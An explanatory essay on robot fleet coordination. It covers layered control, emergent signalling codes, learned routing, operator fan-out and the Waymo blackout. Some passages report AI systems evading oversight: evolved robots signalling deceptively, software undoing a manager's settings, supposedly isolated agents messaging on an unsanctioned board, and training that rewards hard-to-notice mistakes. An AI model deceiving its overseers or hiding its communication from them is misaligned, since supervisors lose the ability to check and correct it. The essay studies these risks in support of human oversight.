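Amazon's wheeled carriers mostly need routes. A humanoid robot also has to keep its balance and decide where to put its hands, and no fleet-wide program could make all those decisions fast enough. According to The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026), the London company Humanoid introduced KinetIQ in February 2026. The framework divides these decisions among four layers.

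Suppose a shop needs more bottles of oil from its back room. The top layer, System 3, gives the job to one of the robots. For that robot, System 2 uses a language model to break the job into steps, such as driving to the shelf and picking up a bottle. During each step, System 1, a vision-language-action model, updates the target positions for the hands and torso five to ten times a second. System 0 adjusts the joints 50 times a second to move towards those positions while keeping the robot upright.

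In Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, a technical overview, people can use System 3 to cancel or reassign a job or pause operations, and System 2 to give one robot new instructions in ordinary words. Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ* adds that a person can take over a robot's body by remote control. The fleet layer can also bring in a person when a robot gets stuck. System 1 keeps estimating how many steps remain, and if the number stops falling, System 2 can try again or pass the problem up to the fleet layer.

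The fleet layer records assignments, failures and human interventions. A supervisor could use these records to find out which robot had a job and when somebody overrode that robot. It would be much harder to find out why the robot reached for one bottle and not the one beside it, because a learned policy made that choice.

Humanoid chose separate layers partly because they make the system easier to understand, but it expects the boundaries between them to blur as the technology improves. It also suggests training policies during real work by counting each operator intervention against the policy. That makes sense if operators notice every serious mistake, but if they miss some, the training will favour both good work and mistakes that are hard to notice. Humanoid gives no fleet size for KinetIQ and acknowledges that much of the work remains to be done.

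### Robots that negotiate

Robots can also divide up work without a central program assigning it. For example, a hospital robot whose battery is too low to finish its linen round can ask nearby robots to take over. If three reply that they could start in four, seven and twelve minutes, it hands the round to the one that can start in four. None of the robots needs a map of the whole fleet's work, and the exchange still succeeds if one of them breaks down. But the robot that can start soonest may be the only one near the operating theatre, and its reply doesn't take that into account.

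*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version. Each robot keeps its own control software, and all of them share a registry of what each can do and a protocol for handing over tasks. The design also includes an audit service and a layer for human oversight. Negotiating robots need such additions more than a coordinator does, because two robots can reach an agreement without recording it, while a coordinator has to keep track of assignments to do its job. People can read whatever messages the robots save if engineers wrote the message format, but they may not be able to if the robots learned their own signalling code.

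### Robots that watch each other or their surroundings

Robots can coordinate without messages through stigmergy, in which one robot changes the surroundings and the change affects what others do next. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest without a leader, each adding material where earlier work prompts it to. The robot mowers in the park coordinate this way when they head for the longest grass, because each strip that one mower cuts sends the others elsewhere.

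Robots that coordinate through changes to their surroundings leave a poor record of what each one did. Short grass shows that something mowed it, but not which mower or when. People can also easily influence these robots by changing the surroundings, sometimes by accident. If hospital robots restock any shelf they find empty, a cleaner who clears a shelf to wipe it will trigger a delivery without meaning to.

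eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* (11 May 2026) describes a video in which two humanoid robots from the American company Figure tidy a bedroom in under two minutes, hanging up clothes, taking out rubbish and making the bed together. According to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the robots coordinated without messages, a shared planner or a central coordinator. Both ran the same learned vision-language-action policy, and each relied only on its own cameras.

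Making a bed is a hard test of this kind of coordination because a duvet has no fixed shape and no natural dividing line between the two robots' halves. When one robot pulls, the fabric slides and the other has to adjust its grip, which moves the fabric again. Figure says the policy has to update its predictions tens of times a second.

If the video is genuine and uncut, it proves that two robots did this at least once. It doesn't show how often they fail, and Figure doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate. By contrast, *Learning from Fleet Experience* ran 120 trials of each policy. Viewers also can't see whether the robots exchanged radio messages, so they have to rely on Figure's account.

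Figure also says that each robot infers its partner's intent from motion. The video is compatible with a simpler explanation, in which each robot responds mainly to the duvet and has learned a routine that happens to fit its partner's. Figure could test this by having one robot stop halfway or replacing it with a person who pulls at the wrong moment. If the other robot is responding to its partner, it should adapt.

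Each robot ran a copy of the same policy, and they divided the work between the left and right sides of the bed by reacting to what their cameras showed. Even complete recordings from both robots would contain no entry assigning those sides. Figure would probably have to retrain the policy to change this division reliably.

### One place to intervene, one point of failure

When a central coordinator plans the robots' routes, a manager can close an aisle after a spill by changing one map, and every robot's next route will avoid it. But if the coordinator crashes, none of the robots get new instructions, and if its map is wrong, they may all get bad routes.

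*Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually centralised system. It used 30 fixed cameras and off-board computers to steer four robots through six aisles. To prevent collisions and deadlocks, the planner let only one robot at a time hold each area where camera views overlapped. The robots carried no navigation hardware for the task, so one that lost its connection would have been unable to navigate.

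Local coordination removes the single point of failure, but also the single place where a person could intervene. This hardly matters with two robots in a bedroom, because a person can walk up to each one. With two thousand robots, there may be no practical way to redirect them all, and stopping a network that has no centre is also difficult.

Being able to intervene in one central place is also less useful if people don't understand the software there. The AI agents in *Late Autumn* raised the planner's throughput by 22 to 60 per cent, but their final changes came to between 700 and 2,400 lines of code. Tang and colleagues could review these changes because the agents had worked in small steps, changing a median of 27 lines at a time. The review found problems that didn't show up in the scores. For example, one new routine could use 0.88 seconds and still give the main search a full second,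 although the whole decision was supposed to take only one. The gains depended on the warehouse's usual mix of work. When outbound deliveries rose from half of all tasks to 80 per cent, most of the improvement disappeared, and two of the six new planners did worse than the original.

Some software that coordinates robots may soon change too often for anyone to review each change. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) describes software that continuously adjusts a planner's settings and tracks the effect on throughput, which rose by an average of 5.0 per cent. If a manager changed one of those settings by hand, the software might change it back.

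Amazon may be shifting some decisions away from people too. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* describes a cart-moving robot that takes requests in ordinary language. Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, said, "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." It is unclear from his description how much of this the robot would do itself and how much a central program would do. Amazon was still piloting the system in its labs and planned to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

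Most large fleets will probably combine central control with direct coordination between robots. For example, robots could settle right of way among themselves but obey a central list of closed aisles. A robot that lost contact with the list would have to either rely on an old copy, and perhaps drive into a spill in a newly closed aisle, or stop, and perhaps block an aisle that all the other robots needed.

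## Can robots develop their own ways of exchanging messages?

Robots have to exchange messages to settle right of way among themselves or pass along a list of closed aisles. Engineers normally decide beforehand what each message means and how it reaches its destination. Robots can learn either of these instead, but learning what messages mean affects people quite differently from learning how to deliver them.

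Suppose a hospital robot in the basement finds the lift out of order, and the robots on the wards need to know. A signalling code determines which pattern of bits stands for "lift out of order". Message routing determines which robots relay the message, such as one on the stairs and then another by the nurses' desk. Researchers call it emergent communication when robots arrive at the code by learning or evolution. A supervisor who intercepts a message in such a code may have no idea what it is about. If the robots learned only the route, the supervisor can still read the message but may not be able to predict which robots will carry it.

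### Robots that evolved a signal

Some of the clearest evidence that robots can develop their own code comes from simulated evolution. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten small robots in an arena three metres square, with one food source and one poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see.

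Thirty numbers determined how a robot responded to its sensors. They started out random, so at first the robots moved and flashed aimlessly. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second on the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second on the poison. The scoring did not reward use of the light. For 500 generations, the computer built each new generation from the most successful fifth of the last one, with some mixing and random changes to the numbers.

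Signalling evolved reliably when all ten robots in a colony were identical and the computer selected whole colonies. In 12 of 20 repetitions the robots lit up near the food, and the others drove towards the light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and the others nearly always learned to keep away. Robots that signalled food did clearly better, with an average score of 260 against 197 for those that signalled poison. Yet a team can get stuck with the worse code. None of these populations switched codes in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signal before its partners changed their response would have misled them.

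Signalling evolved differently when the computer mixed unrelated robots and selected the best individuals. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so each did better if some of the others went elsewhere. The robots evolved to light up when they were far from the food, and in 17 of 20 repetitions the others still tended to drive towards the light. These colonies did worse than colonies with no lights. Floreano and colleagues call this deception, though a controller made of thirty numbers can't have intentions. They then ran evolved controllers on real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones.

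Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) traced how competing robots came to hide what they had found in a follow-up study, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. Early on the robots flashed blue light at random and had no code, but successful robots gathered at the food, so their light was concentrated there and newcomers could follow it. The information the light provided about the food peaked in generation 16, after which robots that stayed dark while feeding did better and multiplied.

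The robots' lights never completely stopped providing information about food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. As more robots concealed food, the light became a poorer guide to it and robots responded to the light less. A robot that still lit up near food therefore lost less by doing so, which weakened the pressure to conceal.

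A fleet that runs one shared policy is more like the colonies of identical robots, so any code it developed would probably be cooperative. Robots from rival companies that compete for the same lift or charging point are more like the unrelated robots. The comparison is loose, because companies rarely evolve their robots this way, but it is a reason to check what each robot's training rewards before trusting its signals.

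### When a signal is worth having

A signal is useless to robots if it carries only information they already have. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, tested this with simulated pairs of e-pucks, round teaching robots about seven centimetres wide. Each pair had to find a patch of food that the robots could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could send a single on-off signal, and its partner could sense the direction it came from. Pairs scored only for time spent on the food. When the robots had a compass pointing to the food, signalling had died out by generation 90, and they spent 93 per cent of their time on the food.

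Without the compass, three runs produced three different signalling habits. One pair signalled almost only while on the food, so the signal in effect meant "food here". Another signalled almost constantly while searching and less steadily on the food, and each robot used the signal to locate its partner. The third pair never signalled. All three pairs spent between 57 and 60 per cent of their time on the food.

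Three new runs in a larger arena produced the same three habits, but this time some worked better than others. The pair with the food signal spent 55 per cent of its time on the food, the silent pair 39 per cent and the beacon pair 23 per cent. Six runs are too few to establish how often each habit arises, and the compass result comes from a single run. Still, one of the three runs at each arena size produced no signal, even though a good signal would have helped a great deal in the larger arena.

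The beacon pair from the small arena had also come to depend on its signal. When Montes-Gonzalez blocked it, the pair's time on the food fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, far below the 57 per cent managed by the pair that had never signalled. Part of the drop may have come from removing an input that was almost always on, which can disrupt a controller regardless of what the input means. Whatever the cause, an operator who shuts down an unwanted channel can leave robots much worse off than if they had never had one.

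Montes-Gonzalez also gave some robots built-in reflexes for exploring and for avoiding obstacles. These robots did worse than those without the reflexes, partly because the reflexes interrupted learned behavior and the partner also triggered the avoidance reflex. When evolution could adjust each reflex's priority, the weight on avoidance fell from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79 in all three runs. Engineers who want a safety reflex to last should therefore prevent training from changing its priority.

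An evolved code may also stop working when conditions change. In an earlier paper, *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026), Montes-Gonzalez moved two evolved controllers from a flat simulation to one with friction, inertia and collisions, without retraining them. In 30 tests, one robot reached the food once and the other never did. Giving the receiver the signal's direction left it closer to the food in seven tests and slightly further away in four, but it still never reached the food.

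Montes-Gonzalez suggests that part of the code's meaning depended on the surroundings where it evolved. That is possible, but the experiment can't show whether the code or the steering failed. These robots already received the direction of the food, so they may hardly have needed a signal. The paper also doesn't report how well the same pair did in the flat simulation.

### Two bits in three arenas

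Companies usually train robots by imitation or reinforcement learning. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning finds useful codes for exchanging messages, and compared those codes with one they wrote themselves.

The experiments use three simulated arenas. In each, one robot knows which of four places is the goal and its partner doesn't. At every decision, the first robot can send two bits, just enough to give each place its own symbol. With the scripted code, the sender always names the goal, so only the receiver has to learn what the symbols mean. Both robots have to learn to use the symbols from scratch with the learned code. Because both senders have the same four symbols, a difference in performance can't be due to one being able to send more information.

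The arenas differ in how closely the robots are physically connected. In one, a drone sees the goal and a wheeled vehicle, which it never touches, has to drive there. In another, two arms carry a bar held only by friction, and one arm receives no information about the target, the bar or its partner's hand. In the last, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so each can sense where the other is going. Chauhan and Bera trained 25 pairs from different random starting points for every arena and type of message. The table shows average success rates.

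| Arena | No messages | Learned code | Scripted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle, never touching | 0.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Two arms carrying a bar | 49.4% | 56.2% | 93.6% |
| Two humanoids joined by a box | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The humanoids did not need messages, but the drone and vehicle did, and they learned a code that worked almost as well as the scripted one. Without messages, the vehicle learned to stand still and its success rate was zero, so comparing against that result exaggerates the benefit of messages. A fairer baseline is a short script that guesses one of the four places and drives there, which succeeded 24.2 per cent of the time.

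The scripted code raised the two arms' success rate by 44 percentage points, so two bits were enough to help. The learned code raised it by 6.8 points, which is small enough to be chance. Many pairs either succeeded most of the time or failed most of the time, with or without messages, and this split is not visible in the average.

The arms failed to find a code, although one existed, because an arm gains nothing by sending a symbol unless its partner responds to it, or by learning a response unless the symbol already means something. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 review, describes the same problem in evolved robots, where a signal or a response that arises alone brings no advantage and so tends to disappear.

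Chauhan and Bera tested this explanation by starting some pairs with a receiver that had already learned the scripted code, though the sender still had to learn what to send. Success rose from 56.2 to 85.7 per cent, with 16 of the 25 pairs improving and only two getting worse. So the arms could use a learned code and keep it. The size of the gain is less informative, because these pairs also inherited trained movements and had twice as much training. Perhaps more training alone would have helped some of the other pairs.

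For about the first two million training steps, the drone and vehicle's code used effectively only one symbol. With more training, a channel that had looked like a failure could be working almost perfectly by 13 million steps. An engineer who checked a new fleet for a private code after a short trial might find nothing and wrongly conclude that none would develop.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning can never solve the arms' problem. RIAL, an older learning method, reached 69.1 per cent there, better than silence but well below the scripted code, and all the tests used one family of training algorithms. The link to physical contact is also less certain, because the three arenas differ in their robots and tasks. Chauhan and Bera could have tested it more directly by letting the second arm see the bar, but they haven't reported that version.

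Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) also found little benefit from a learned code in a much simpler simulation, described in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*. Two agents on a six-by-six grid had to reach different goals, and each could send one bit. One agent was about three times as likely to move up after receiving a 0 as after receiving a 1, so the messages clearly affected behaviour. But replacing every message with a 0 lowered the success rate only from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent. When the agents could see only part of the grid, the same change lowered it from 31.89 to 30.26 per cent.

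These experiments are good evidence that connecting robots is not enough to make them develop a language. Useful codes arose mostly where a partner badly needed one piece of information and could not get it any other way. Robots working in the same space often have cameras, touch or a common map, and can coordinate without messages, as Figure's two humanoids did when making a bed. The scripted code was also at least as good as the emergent one in all three arenas, so engineers have little reason to wait for a code to emerge when they already know what the robots need to tell each other.

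### Codes that only a partner understands

When robots do develop a code, outsiders can find it very hard to understand. Chauhan and Bera took the 25 successful pairs of drones and vehicles and tested all 600 mismatched combinations. Vehicles reached the goal 98.0 per cent of the time with their own partners, but only 14.4 per cent of the time with drones from other runs. That was worse than the 24.2 per cent achieved by the guessing script, which used no messages at all.

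If one drone uses symbol 1 where another uses symbol 3, a program can try to correct the mismatch by swapping the numbers. Chauhan and Bera looked for the best such translation for each combination, but at least 77 per cent of the drop in success remained. Even a deliberately scrambled translation reversed some of the drop, so part of the small improvement had nothing to do with meaning.

Dictionaries may have failed because the symbols carried roughly equal amounts of information about where the goal was and which way the vehicle should steer. Hypothetically, a drone might send the same symbol for "the goal is in the north" and for "turn left", depending on where the vehicle is. Replacing each symbol with a single equivalent can't translate such a code.

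Robots that run one shared policy all use the same code for their messages, so they can understand each other but outsiders can't. Outsiders include other companies' robots and the company's own supervisors. If the company later retrains the policy from scratch, they may also include any robots still running the old version.

### Learning where to send a message

Message routing is easier to learn because every delivery produces a measurement. In *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks* (1994), Boyan and Littman describe a method called Q-routing. Each machine keeps a table of how long it expects a message to take to reach each destination by way of each neighbour, and sends the message to the neighbour with the lowest figure. The neighbour immediately sends back its own estimate of the time remaining. The first machine then corrects its table:

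new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (q + s + t − old estimate)

Here q is the time the message waited in the machine's queue, s is the time it took to transmit, and t is the neighbour's estimate of the time the rest of the trip will take. The learning rate, which Boyan and Littman usually set to 0.5, controls how far one delivery can move the estimate.

Suppose the basement robot estimates that a message will take 10 seconds to reach the pharmacy through the robot on the stairs. The message waits 2 seconds and takes 1 second to transmit, and the robot on the stairs reports that 5 seconds remain, for a total of 8 seconds. That is 2 seconds less than the old estimate, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the basement robot lowers its estimate by 1 second, to 9. It does this without a map of the network or instructions from a central coordinator.

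Boyan and Littman tested Q-routing on a simulated network of 36 machines. In light traffic it did about as well as always using the shortest path. In heavy traffic the shortest paths jammed, because two machines in the middle each lay on more than about 570 of the 1,260 possible routes, or nearly half. Q-routing learned to send some messages by longer routes. It also adapted quickly when the researchers cut links.

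In Q-routing, a machine updates its estimate only for the neighbour it uses, so it can miss a faster route. If the basement robot estimates that the route by way of the lift takes 12 seconds when it takes 6, it will keep using the stairs and never correct the estimate. For this reason, Q-routing kept using some detours after heavy traffic had cleared. Boyan and Littman tried having each machine ask all its neighbours for their estimates before every decision. The network then found the shortcuts, but in heavy traffic it kept switching between two routes and jamming each in turn.

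Tao, Baxter and Weaver point out two more faults in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, which went online in 2025 but appears to date from about 2001. Q-routing sends all traffic for one destination over a single link, even when splitting it would be faster. Two machines can also base their estimates on each other's, so that an error takes a long time to disappear.

Their own method learned to split traffic. It also learned to cooperate in a small network where machine A could reach C directly or, more quickly, through B. At first A avoided B, which was sending half of the messages for C the wrong way. Once B had learned the right way, A began to rely on B. This looks like the problem the two arms failed to solve, but B had messages of its own to deliver and could improve without help from A, whereas the sender and receiver of a new code have to improve together.

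A more recent system applies learned routing to robots that move in and out of radio contact. Lozano-Cuadra, Soret and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Decentralized Routing Policies via Graph Attention-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated rovers that explore the Moon and send maps back to a lander. A rover behind a crater may have no link to the lander, so it has to decide whether to store its maps or pass them to another rover. It decides based on a few facts about itself and its neighbours, such as how full their memories are and how soon their planned routes will bring them within range of the lander.

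In unfamiliar terrain with three to five rovers, the best version of the learned policy delivered 6.4 per cent more maps than a method that used the shortest available path, and 10 per cent more than one that spread copies among several rovers. With ten rovers, twice as many as it had trained with, the same policy delivered 97.5 per cent of the maps. The copying method delivered 77.8 per cent because it filled the rovers' memories. The shortest-path method did about as well as the learned policy with ten rovers, but only because the simulation gave it up-to-date information about every link with no overhead.

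No real rover has used this policy, and the simulation assumed that a link's speed didn't fall with distance. The design still suits human oversight fairly well. A central server trained the policy, which then stayed fixed, so engineers could test the exact version the rovers would use. Q-routing keeps learning while it runs, so a network may route messages differently after it has passed a test. In both systems engineers chose what the messages mean, so a person who intercepted one of the rovers' packets would find a map in a known format, whatever route it had taken.

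### Can people read a learned code?

Researchers have begun to write programs that decipher learned codes. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, studied a guessing game played by software agents, not robots. A speaker sees a picture and sends a string of symbols, and a listener uses it to pick the same picture from a set. The deciphering program groups the messages by some property of the pictures, such as whether they contain a circle, and looks for symbols that stay the same within a group. It discards symbols that are the same in every message, since they carry no information.

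This worked reasonably well for simple drawings of two shapes. In one code, seven of the ten symbols never changed. The other three indicated some of the shapes and whether both were filled in. The program thus showed that the speaker left out where the shapes were relative to each other.

The agents did poorly at this version of the game, with the listener picking the right drawing at most 36 per cent of the time. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, it was right about 95 per cent of the time, but those messages were much harder to interpret. Similar photographs did not get similar messages, and in one speaker's code an entire pattern of symbols stood for a single idea, such as skateboarding. The program therefore gave the least insight into the codes that worked. This doesn't prove that better codes are harder to read, because the drawings and photographs differed so much.

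The program also finds only what people think to look for, because it compares the messages with a list of properties they choose. Choosing that list was easy for drawings of two shapes. For hospital robots, the list might include places, tasks and faults. If a symbol meant "a person is watching", nobody would discover it unless they had recorded when people were watching.

Supervisors can learn something about a code without reading it by blocking or scrambling the messages and seeing what changes, as Montes-Gonzalez did with the e-pucks. These tests show how much the robots rely on the messages, and sometimes which part matters, such as the direction a signal comes from. They can't show what a particular message meant when something went wrong.

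### Robots that use ordinary language

The simplest way to avoid an unreadable code is to not let robots invent one. Engineers can write a fixed set of messages, or have the robots use ordinary language, which has become practical now that language models can plan a robot's work. In the hypothetical hospital, the basement robot could send "Lift B is out of order, use the stairs", and a duty manager could read that in a log without a program to decipher it.

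Ordinary language also helps robots that have never worked together. Montes-Gonzalez cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues, which found that agents could communicate to some extent with unfamiliar teammates if their learned code relied on a shared representation such as natural language. Separately trained codes are a nuisance, but they could also keep robots from combining, much like the different languages planned in Čapek's play. Robots that all use English would not have this obstacle.

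A shorter code makes sense for quick reactions. The two arms made 40 decisions a second, and a sentence would be a clumsy way to send two bits that often. Engineers could sensibly keep ordinary language for tasks, faults and agreements, and write a short code for movement. Even then, a readable message may be incomplete. A robot might report that it is taking the stairs because the lift is broken, when its policy chose the stairs for some other reason. A log also helps only if it records every channel the robots use.

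In August 2026 the AI evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI software agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Putting software agents in separate compartments therefore doesn't guarantee that they can't exchange messages, which is relevant to robots whose policies run on shared cloud servers. The case doesn't show that robots would find such a channel through their own radios or use one to coordinate physical work.

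## How many robots can people direct at once?

A supervisor who can read every message in a robot network still has limited time to read and answer them. The number of robots that one person can effectively supervise is called fan-out. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that no single number applies everywhere, because fan-out varies widely with the task, the controls and the robots' behavior. But researchers have a standard way to estimate it for a given job.

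### The standard estimate

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the estimate as:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long a person takes to get it working properly again. Suppose a hospital robot works unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. Its supervisor can help 20 other robots for 30 seconds each while it works, and so can direct 21 robots in total.

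A supervisor with 21 such robots would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time did significantly worse, and staying under that limit would cut the 21 robots to 14. The robots would also have to need help one at a time, in turn. In practice, two will get stuck at once and one will have to wait, or a robot will get stuck and nobody will notice. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot in the example waited an average of one minute, the estimate would fall from 21 to 7.

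They measured these waits with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Delays were longest when people didn't notice a problem, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue. Some people forgot about a drone that was circling over its target, and others let one fly into a danger zone while they were doing nothing else. Counting the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped.

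The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak, but some problems still went unnoticed even with the most automated one.

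*Fan-out*, an earlier paper by Olsen and Wood (2004), gives two more reasons to expect a lower number. First, interaction time should grow with the number of robots. Before solving a robot's problem, the supervisor has to check all the robots, choose one and remember what it was doing, and checking them takes longer in a larger fleet. Second, neglect time turned out shorter in use than in tests. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot would run before it got stuck, but people stepped in sooner, either because they could see a dead end coming or because they didn't trust the robot to get around it. Making robots more reliable may therefore increase fan-out only a little until supervisors believe the robots have improved.

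### When every robot needs help at once

A company that plans its staffing around averages can be badly wrong even if the averages are accurate. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 delivery robots, each robot needs an average of one minute of help every ten hours. That adds up to 800 minutes of work every 600 minutes, enough to keep 1.3 people busy. If the company puts five people on duty, at least one is almost always free.

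Then heavy snow hides the kerbs, and each robot needs a minute of help every ten minutes. Helping all 800 robots now takes 80 people. In the first ten minutes every robot sends a request, the five people answer 50 of them, and 750 robots are left waiting. Even if no robot sent another request, the five would need two and a half hours to clear the backlog.

Five people were enough on ordinary days because the robots' problems were unrelated and rarely happened at the same time. But robots that share one policy in one city tend to get confused by the same things at once. The operator could keep 80 people on duty in case that happens, but on ordinary days it would be paying about 78 of them to wait. A competitor that didn't do this would look just as reliable until it snowed.

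### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility company said the major outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car could also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, then wait for the answer.

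Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It directed its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

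The cars handled most intersections well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Only some crossings led to a request, so a car could be very good at dark signals even while the fleet as a whole was overwhelming its staff.

One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Waymo at first treated the number of stalled cars as confidential, but its filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these, the car then drove on by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 cars were there.

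The stalled Waymos still caused serious disruption. According to the Transportation Authority, they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The surge in requests had slowed that line too, so the city could not easily tell the company which cars were in the way. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

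Waymo said it added the confirmation checks out of caution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts, so they cross dark intersections with fewer requests. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, and the system alerts them when requests about dead signals suddenly rise.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Waymo's own timeline supports him. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and the company had been recalling some cars since about 3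 pm because its own buildings had lost power. But software and staffing are hard to separate here, since the number of people needed depends on how often the cars request help, and Waymo's main remedy was to reduce those requests.

Missy Cummings, who had worked out the effect of waiting times on fan-out 17 years earlier, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time.

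Bryant Walker Smith raised a different problem in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Smith noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the first may free all five, while answering the other four frees none. A company that treats each car as independent has no reason to answer the first car first. Smith also suspected that Waymo, like others in the industry, was poor at sorting requests when there were too many, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

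He called this part of his argument speculation, and Waymo has not confirmed it. But the company later told city officials that it was creating a kind of triage system for operational problems, which suggests that its old way of prioritizing them could have been better.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Two months after the blackout, Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. They also have little power to clear a road themselves. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but had never done so outside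 training.

To judge how close the staff are to their limit, outsiders would need to know how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes, as well as the ratio of 43 to one. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven self-driving companies in early 2026, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in.

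A rough calculation suggests how little spare capacity the workers could have had. Suppose all 70 had stopped serving other cities and helped only the 829 cars in the blackout area, at 30 seconds per answer. Answering every car once would have taken about six minutes. In that time, a car crossing a dark district could easily reach its next dead signal and need another answer.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo's product director said the company analyses demand closely and can add remote workers to match it. The company would not say how many people it had added for surges. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate day to day but not in a disaster. The same would be true of the five people and 800 robots in the invented snowfall.

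Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking intersections flooded by rain in November 2026, before Waymo paused its service in the city. The article does not mention a backlog of requests, so the cause may have been different, and the cars may have been unable to judge the water. Still, a single event had again affected many cars at once, less than a year after the blackout.

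### Sending people where they are most needed

An operator that can't have enough people for a surge can still use the people it has well. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) describes a method that Hoque and colleagues developed for sharing a few people among many robots. Each robot computes its own priority score, which might rise, for example, when its policy is less certain what to do. A program assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. These people take over by remote control, and their corrections help train the shared policy, so the fleet should need less help over time.

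The method also comes with a way to compare different rules for assigning people:

return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human actions)

The reward is a score for how well the robots do their work. If two rules produce the same reward in the same fleet, but one needs half as many human actions, its return is about twice as high.

Hoque and colleagues compared five rules on three simulated tasks, with 100 robots and 10 simulated people. They then had four real robot arms push cubes to target positions. The arms stood in two laboratories about a kilometre apart, and two people in a third place helped them by keyboard. Robohub reports that the trends with real arms roughly matched those in the simulations, but gives no figures. The physical trial had one person for every two robots, so it tested the principle but provided little evidence about whether one person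 could serve dozens.

The method assumes that each robot works in its own surroundings, such as its own bin on an assembly line. In San Francisco, the cars shared the streets and could block one another. A car at the back of a jam might get a high score because it has waited longest, even though an answer would help only if it went to the car at the front. The scores would have to include how many other robots each one is holding up.

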